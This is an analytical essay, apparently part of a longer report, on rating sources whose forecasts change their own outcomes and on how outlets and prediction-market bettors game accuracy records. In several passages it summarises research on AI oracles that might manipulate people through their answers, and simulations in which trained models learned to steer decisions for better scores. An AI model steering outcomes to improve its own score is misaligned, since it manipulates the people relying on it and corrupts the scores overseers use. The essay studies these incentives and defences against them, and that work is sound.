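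Their other solution is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the part that measures unpredictability. For Tarnbrook Savings, a forecast of 50% then scores 0, and forecasts of 0% and 100% both score 0.01, so the accurate forecast does only slightly better. The developer also has to estimate the true probability from repeated cases. With 20 similar banks and a forecast of 100% for each, the typical chance error in the score would be about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 difference the developer wants to measure.

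*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has forecasters compete instead. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the council towards a more predictable contractor would make everyone's forecast more accurate, so no one would gain from it. Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters and a suitable rule for combining their forecasts, the decision-maker chooses the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result.

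In Hudson's simulations, which had eight actions and eight outcomes, AI models trained to compete in this way became more accurate across all the actions. Models trained without competition learned to steer decisions and became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but rival newspapers would not know them.

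The proofs also cover only forecasts about the results of a decision, not plain claims such as "the bank will fail". For plain claims, competition could reward exaggeration. Suppose the county paper forecasts a 50% chance that Tarnbrook Savings will fail, and the Gazette says it certainly will. If readers give the two papers equal weight, the bank fails 70% of the time. The Gazette's expected Brier score is then 0.30 against the county paper's 0.25, and lower is better, so the Gazette loses. If an AI assistant cites only the Gazette, the bank fails 90% of the time, and the Gazette wins with 0.10 against 0.25. In this example, competition discourages exaggeration only if no paper has too much of the audience.

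### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a more direct solution. They worried that a very capable AI system that only answers questions might use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. If people see the answer, the AI gets a score of zero whatever happens. With a proper scoring rule, the AI's best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive to manipulate disappears because the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the score.

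The table shows expected scores for forecasts about Tarnbrook Savings. In the first two rows, everyone sees the forecast, and in the last row, nobody does.

| Scoring method | "0%" | "10%" | "50%" | "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Gap from true probability only | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, withheld forecasts only | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

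Only the last method identifies 10% as the best forecast and heavily penalises the alarmist.

The drawback is that a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company's profit was a fixed number if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction if people did. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but the predictions people saw stayed wrong. Similarly, a forecast of 10% for Tarnbrook Savings is correct only if nobody reads it, so the method is better for rating sources than for telling depositors what will happen.

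An AI assistant could apply the idea to sources. Whenever a source made a claim that could affect its own outcome, the assistant would, with a probability of one in ten, withhold the claim from every answer until the outcome was known. Only the withheld claims would count towards the source's accuracy record.

Suppose a source makes 400 claims that shops, cafés or gyms will close within six months, and each behaves like the claim about the bank. The assistant passes on 360 of the claims and withholds 40. About 324 of the 360 will come true, but only about 4 of the 40. The source would look 82% accurate across all 400 claims, but its accuracy on the withheld claims is 10%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to expose an alarmist, but not to distinguish a source that is right 10% of the time from one that is right 15% of the time. If all 400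 claims had been usable, the standard error would have been 1.5 points.

The assistant has to withhold the claim from all its users, because if it hid the claim from only a tenth of them, the rest could still drive the café out of business. People may still read the claim in the newspaper, but that is acceptable because an anchor only has to be unaffected by the model's citations.

Other assistants are more of a problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one AI system's answer and then asking a second system the same question, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second answer. If two assistants each withheld 10% of claims independently, only 1% of claims would be withheld by both, leaving 4 usable claims out of 400. To withhold the same claims, the assistants would have to share a random draw.

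The method suits local businesses because there are many of them and their outcomes are mostly separate. Withholding a claim about a café in one town should have little effect on a gym in another. The method works poorly for claims that a national bank will fail. The assistant would pass on 90% of these claims and learn nothing from them, so at one claim a year, collecting 40 usable cases would take about 400 years. Even when the assistant withheld a claim, the news would spread in other ways, and a run on one bank can start runs on others.

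### The cost of withholding a warning

Withholding can do good or harm, depending on the claim. If the assistant withholds 40 of the claims about closing businesses, about 32 businesses survive that would otherwise have closed. If the 400 claims were instead warnings of separate local disease outbreaks, each outbreak having a 90% chance of happening without a warning and 10% with one, withholding 40 would cause about 32 extra outbreaks. But an accurate record is also most needed for warnings like these, because heeding them makes their sources look wrong.

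The same choice arises in medicine when doctors use a model's risk scores to decide on treatment, because the treatment changes the data needed to update the model. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose a holdout set, a group of patients whose care is not guided by the score. A larger group makes the updated score better but leaves more patients without a score to guide their care. They prove that with a well-chosen group size, total costs need to grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people, so with eight times as many people, the total cost quadruples and the cost per person halves.

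They apply their methods to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, and call a holdout set a safe and viable way to update such scores. By "safe" they mainly mean that it avoids a biased model. Fybish and Susnjak stress the ethical concerns about the people held out, and those concerns remain however efficiently the researchers choose the group.

A larger supply of claims helps an AI assistant too. With 4,000 comparable claims, it could get 40 usable cases by withholding only 1% of them. Withholding a warning about contaminated water would still be unacceptable, so the developer would have to exempt claims where silence could injure someone and find another way to score them.

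*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI system about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It proposes a design that withholds predictions only in the AI's planning model, so nobody in the real world misses a warning. But a developer who used this design to rate newspapers would be scoring them against simulated outcomes instead of observed ones, and the record would be only as good as the simulation.

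### Choosing a method for the record

The simplest option is to leave self-altering claims out of the accuracy record. If they are 5% of the Gazette's claims, an audit of 400 claims loses 20, and its margin of error rises only from 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points. A source that mostly issues warnings might have too few claims left to rate, and its reckless predictions would not count against it.

A checker can recognise these claims using the earlier test of whether readers can still affect the outcome. They are less likely to affect it over a short time horizon. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of COVID-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland who predicted only a short period ahead, in which new public health measures were unlikely to have much effect.

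Scoring conditional versions keeps more of the claims, and it suits decisions with a few clear options, such as whether to put up flood barriers. But the checker has to know how the claim affects the outcome, not just that it might. Newspapers also rarely print forecasts for every option, so the checker would often have to guess what the Gazette would have forecast for the others. Claims about options nobody chose would stay untested.

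A third option is to score the claim against the evidence available when the source made it. Before the assistant passes on the claim about Tarnbrook Savings, a panel could examine the bank's accounts and estimate its chance of failing if nobody hears the claim. Each source is then scored by the squared gap between its estimate and the panel's. If the panel says 10%, a source that says the bank will fail scores 0.81 and one that says 10% scores 0, whatever happens later. A health agency whose warning prevented an epidemic would keep its good record.

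Scoring a forecast against the panel's opinion measures agreement with the panel. A reporter who knew about a hidden fraud at a bank would get a poor score despite being right, and a panel that relied on well-known newspapers would let exposure affect the accuracy record again. The developer could use the panel for every forecast to avoid deciding which ones affect their own outcomes, but for forecasts that people can't affect, that would replace a real outcome with an opinion.

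Random withholding keeps real outcomes but loses most of the cases and whatever good the withheld claims would have done. It is also the only one of the four methods that tests whether claims are self-altering. If claims come true equally often whether or not the assistant passes them on, its citations probably have little effect. With 360 claims passed on, 40 withheld and a base rate of 10%, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points, but would often miss smaller ones.

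Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, automate a related test for streams of data. Their method assigns predictions in a checkerboard pattern instead of using the usual model. One group of cases gets "yes" and another gets "no", and the two swap after a set period. If a kind of case becomes more or less common depending on its assigned prediction, the predictions are probably changing the data.

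The test worked well on artificial data and on three datasets to which the researchers had added such effects. Longer periods between swaps made detection easier. But the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect, and each simulated run used 100,000 cases, far more than any newspaper could supply. Fybish and Susnjak note that the test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unethical. An assistant could instead alternate which kinds of claim it cites from month to month, without changing the claims themselves, although this would also delay some warnings.

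For an ordinary newspaper, leaving these claims out is probably best, because it removes little from the record and needs no experiment on the public. Sources that mainly issue warnings need the panel's judgment, which the developer should show separately from the accuracy record because it is not a finding about what happened. Random withholding is easiest to defend for numerous, low-stakes local claims.

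Whichever method the developer chooses, the checker should label a claim as one that affects its own outcome before the outcome is known. Otherwise, a source whose warning did not come true could always say that people had acted on it.

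## How sources and bettors game an accuracy record

Excusing a failed warning is one of several ways to protect an accuracy record without being more accurate. Once editors know that checkers are counting, they can also choose safer claims, word them loosely, remove the ones that prove wrong, or put pressure on whoever judges them. They can do this without being cynical. For example, editors who drop riskier stories because they hurt their newspaper's rating may think they are just being careful.

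### Padding the record

Suppose the Gazette prints 1,000 checkable statements a month. Of these, 900 are routine, with 36 errors, and 100 are about court cases, with 14 errors, so the paper is 95% accurate. The editor then adds 1,000 statements that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as sunset times and last night's football scores. If they are all true, the record shows 50 errors in 2,000 statements, or 97.5% accuracy, but the court reports are as unreliable as before. A random audit of 400 statements would not correct this, because it would sample the new mix and find about 10 errors instead of 20.

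Those 2.5 points have a larger effect when an AI assistant's citations depend on the rating. If the record makes up half of the rating, they raise the rating by 1.25 points directly. In the earlier example of a strong loop, that increase grows to 2.3 points and brings the Gazette 5.1 more citations per 100 answers.

Giving the accuracy record more weight in the rating weakens the loop but increases the reward for gaming the record. The same padding gains a source 4.3 citations per 100 answers when the record makes up a quarter of the rating, and 5.6 when it makes up the whole rating.

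Scoring each topic separately, with fixed weights, prevents the simplest padding, in which accurate sunset times make up for errors in court reports. The editor can still pad within a topic. Adding 300 true statements about which courtroom a case is in would cut the court error rate from 14% to 3.5%.

Adjusting for difficulty helps with that, if the developer measures difficulty by how often other outlets get similar claims wrong. But an owner with several websites could publish deliberate mistakes about courtrooms on a minor one, making the subject look hard so that the main outlet gets more credit for covering it accurately. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude an outlet's sister sites when estimating difficulty.

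Forethought expects that reliability scores could reward boring sources, and suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims. Someone then has to decide which claims are interesting. If the developer measures interest by clicks or citations, exposure affects the rating again and newspapers have a reason to sensationalise. It would be safer to ask people to judge the claims without seeing the outlet's name, and to show the result beside the accuracy record instead of combining the two.

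### Vague wording and missing failures

Vague wording can raise a source's expected score even under Forethought's method, which averages a claim's score over its plausible readings. Suppose the editor thinks the swimming pool has a 50% chance of reopening by 1 June, an 80% chance by 21 June and a 95% chance by 31 August. Printing "by 1 June" gives an expected score of 0.5, while "by summer" gives 0.74 with the weights used earlier. Averaging does limit the gain, since scoring only the most generous reading would give 0.95.

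Scoring only the strictest plausible reading would remove the gain, but it would also encourage the Gazette to print that the pool "may" reopen, a claim that can't be wrong. The checker would therefore have to leave such statements out of the score and report how many there are.

Editors can also delete statements that turn out to be wrong. If the Gazette quietly removes 30 of its 50 wrong statements before they are checked, 20 errors remain among 970 statements, and it appears to be 97.9% accurate. The developer can prevent this by drawing the sample from copies saved on the day of publication. Publishers may then block the archiving software or move their riskier claims to phone alerts and live broadcasts, which are harder to save.

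Forethought would also track who deletes things. Under a simple count of deletions, a newspaper that withdrew a libellous story would score worse than one that left it up, so the count should exclude removals that come with a public notice.

People can make up a record when nobody keeps a complete one. Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) describes an advertising campaign by Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, in which paid influencers showed off fake winning bets.

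### New names and old reputations

A source with a bad record can start again under another name. With the Beta(18, 2) prior from the earlier example, a site that got 300 of 500 claims right has an estimated accuracy of 0.61. If its owner closes it and opens a new one, the new site starts at 0.9.

An owner can also run many newsletters at once and keep only those that turn out to be right. Sixteen newsletters can cover every possible combination of answers to four yes-or-no questions, so one of them is certain to get all four right. The prior makes this trick almost worthless, because four correct answers raise the estimate only from 0.9 to 0.917. A bigger problem is that an owner with a bad record can start over with a new site. Giving every new site a lower starting estimate would make this less attractive but would hurt honest newcomers. Pooling the records of sites with the same owner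 is fairer, though it gives owners a reason to hide their ownership. NewsGuard takes off 7.5 points for undisclosed ownership, a penalty that an owner with a terrible record might accept.

Someone can also exploit a source's good reputation to spread false claims. Suppose the Gazette reports carefully for years, then prints ten false statements about a rival of its owner's building firm. If auditors check one statement in 30, there is a 71% chance that they check none of the ten. Even if they caught all ten, the Gazette's accuracy over 500 claims would fall by only about two percentage points. The model's developer could have checkers examine every statement that affects the owner's interests and publish that result separately, but this works only if the owner has disclosed those interests.

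### Reporting what readers expect

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that outlets can have a reason to distort the news even if readers want only the truth and no editor has a political motive. In its model, some outlets always learn the truth and report it, while ordinary outlets get an imperfect signal and choose what to report. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its report fits what they already believe. This is reasonable because a well-informed outlet will usually report things that were likely to be true.

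Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that Tarnbrook's council overspent. Half the outlets are well informed, and the ordinary ones have information that is right 80% of the time. If every outlet is honest, readers who see an outlet report overspending should put the chance that it is well informed at 53%. If it reports that the council kept to its budget, they should put the chance at 44%. An ordinary outlet whose information points to no overspending would therefore look better informed if it reported the opposite, even though its information has a 63% chance of being right.

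An outlet that slants its reports risks readers later finding out what happened. A well-informed outlet is never wrong in this model, so one mistake shows readers that an outlet is ordinary. With these numbers, an ordinary outlet does better by reporting honestly if readers have more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Below that, ordinary outlets sometimes slant their reports. Readers know this and trust the news less, so the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce the slant.

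The model assumes that readers draw correct conclusions from what they see, and that outlets care about their reputation for quality and know what readers believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro offer several kinds of evidence that fit its predictions. They also studied the political slant of American newspapers. According to The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, they found that papers with a Republican slant circulated more widely in zip codes with many registered Republicans. Slant was more closely related to readers' preferences than to owners' politics. These findings fit the model, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that people like to read what they agree with, which an accuracy record would do much less to change.

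If the model is right, an accuracy record should reduce slant on claims that someone will settle, because it makes the truth more likely to come out. Outlets could still slant everything else. And if an AI judge settles claims by consulting well-known outlets, a newspaper would get the best record by printing what the judge is likely to conclude, true or not.

### Attacks on the verdict

Prediction markets such as Polymarket show what people will do when a lot of money depends on how someone settles a claim. In November 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to settle the bet. "Yes" would win if any part of a certain intersection was red on the map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 November, even if Russia later lost control of it.

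A map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and bets on "Yes" won. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) says that someone made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November and that it was gone before the next day's work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, about 18 hours before the deadline.

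Users had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An anonymous source said it had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The timing strongly suggests a link with the bet, but neither report proves that whoever edited the map made money from it.

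In the second case, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported on 10 March 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) says that strangers began asking him to change "missile" to "interceptor debris". One circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another offered a fellow journalist a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian. A man who said Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000 then threatened Fabian's life and described his family.

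Fabian left his report unchanged and went to the police. He told the Washington Post that the threats had frightened him enough to consider revising it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. When Protos published *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, the bet had twice come out as "Yes" and was awaiting a final vote.

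Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, cast that vote, so bettors can also try to manipulate it. In March 2025, a Polymarket bet on a deal between Ukraine and the United States paid out as "Yes" before anyone had confirmed a deal. Many users suspected a large token holder of swinging the vote, according to Cryptonewz (2025). Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon but refused refunds. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg report that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in such votes.

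A newspaper's editor has a similar, if smaller, interest in the verdict because it affects the paper's rating. The rule for the Gazette's swimming pool story requires the council's log to show paying swimmers by 1 June. An editor with a friend at the council could arrange for one person to buy a ticket on the evening of 1 June.

### What the markets changed

Later contracts are harder to win with a brief edit. Polymarket's bet on the Ukrainian settlement of Havrylivka requires the red shading to last through the institute's next full daily update, and a Polymarket bet that runs to the end of 2026 has a similar rule. The institute now also marks its map as provisional while staff are editing it. The Myrnohrad edit would not have met the new requirement because it was gone by morning, but a false edit that got into the finalised map still would.

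On 23 March 2026, Polymarket published rules that prohibit trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome of the underlying event. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that Polymarket's rival Kalshi also took steps against insider trading. Polymarket's wording doesn't quite fit the Myrnohrad case, since someone who edits a map affects how the bet is settled but not the battle itself. It also does little to protect a journalist in Fabian's position, whose harassers had no authority over the event. A Polymarket contract for 25 March still excluded intercepted missiles, so one reporter's description of an explosion could again have affected the payout.

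Using several sources would reduce the incentive to bribe or threaten any one person. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Kupiansk by...?* uses a second map, DeepStateMap, only if the institute's map is unavailable. Requiring two of three maps to agree would be a stronger safeguard. If each map had an independent 2% chance of containing a planted error on the deciding day, the chance that at least two did would be about 0.1%. Requiring all three to agree would be a mistake, because a bettor who wanted "No" would then need to corrupt only one.

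However, the mapmakers may not cooperate. The Institute for the Study of War says it does not consent to anyone settling bets with its maps, and DeepState has also objected, according to Meduza (2025). Keeping an accuracy record is a more respectable use than settling bets, but a council clerk might still stop publishing the admissions log if editors start calling about it. The extra sources also have to be independent, not copies of one report.

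### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

A developer could make gaming harder by hiding part of the method. Forethought suggests sometimes changing the tests for AI systems so developers can't optimise for them. For ratings of public figures and organisations, though, it thinks people must be able to audit the method, partly because unreliable sources will want to discredit the ratings. It adds that openness may help protect the rater from lawsuits.

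These aims are compatible if the developer keeps only the sample secret. The Gazette could know the scoring rules in advance but not which 400 statements the checkers will draw. After the audit, the developer would publish the sample, the evidence and the verdicts. Hiding the rules until after the audit would stop editors from tailoring stories to them, but it would also let the rater change a rule after seeing who benefits. The developer could prevent such changes by giving an outsider a sealed copy of the rules beforehand. Even then, a staff member could sell the rules, which would help only the newspapers that paid.

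Raters have their own interests. NewsGuard plans to share its chatbot's revenue with publishers, so it will be paying some of the outlets it scores. That isn't evidence of bias, but a developer should have someone without such ties recheck a sample of its verdicts.

Publishers can also have a stake in how claims turn out. Columbia Journalism Review (2026) reports that Polymarket and similar sites have announced partnerships with CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and Yahoo Finance in the past year. A news organisation could then earn money from a betting site whose bets its own reports help to settle. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

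Forethought also warns that unreliable sources may set up rival rating tools. A developer who averages several ratings to avoid depending on one firm would then let those sources help set their own ratings, unless each rater has to publish the claims it checked and the evidence for its verdicts.
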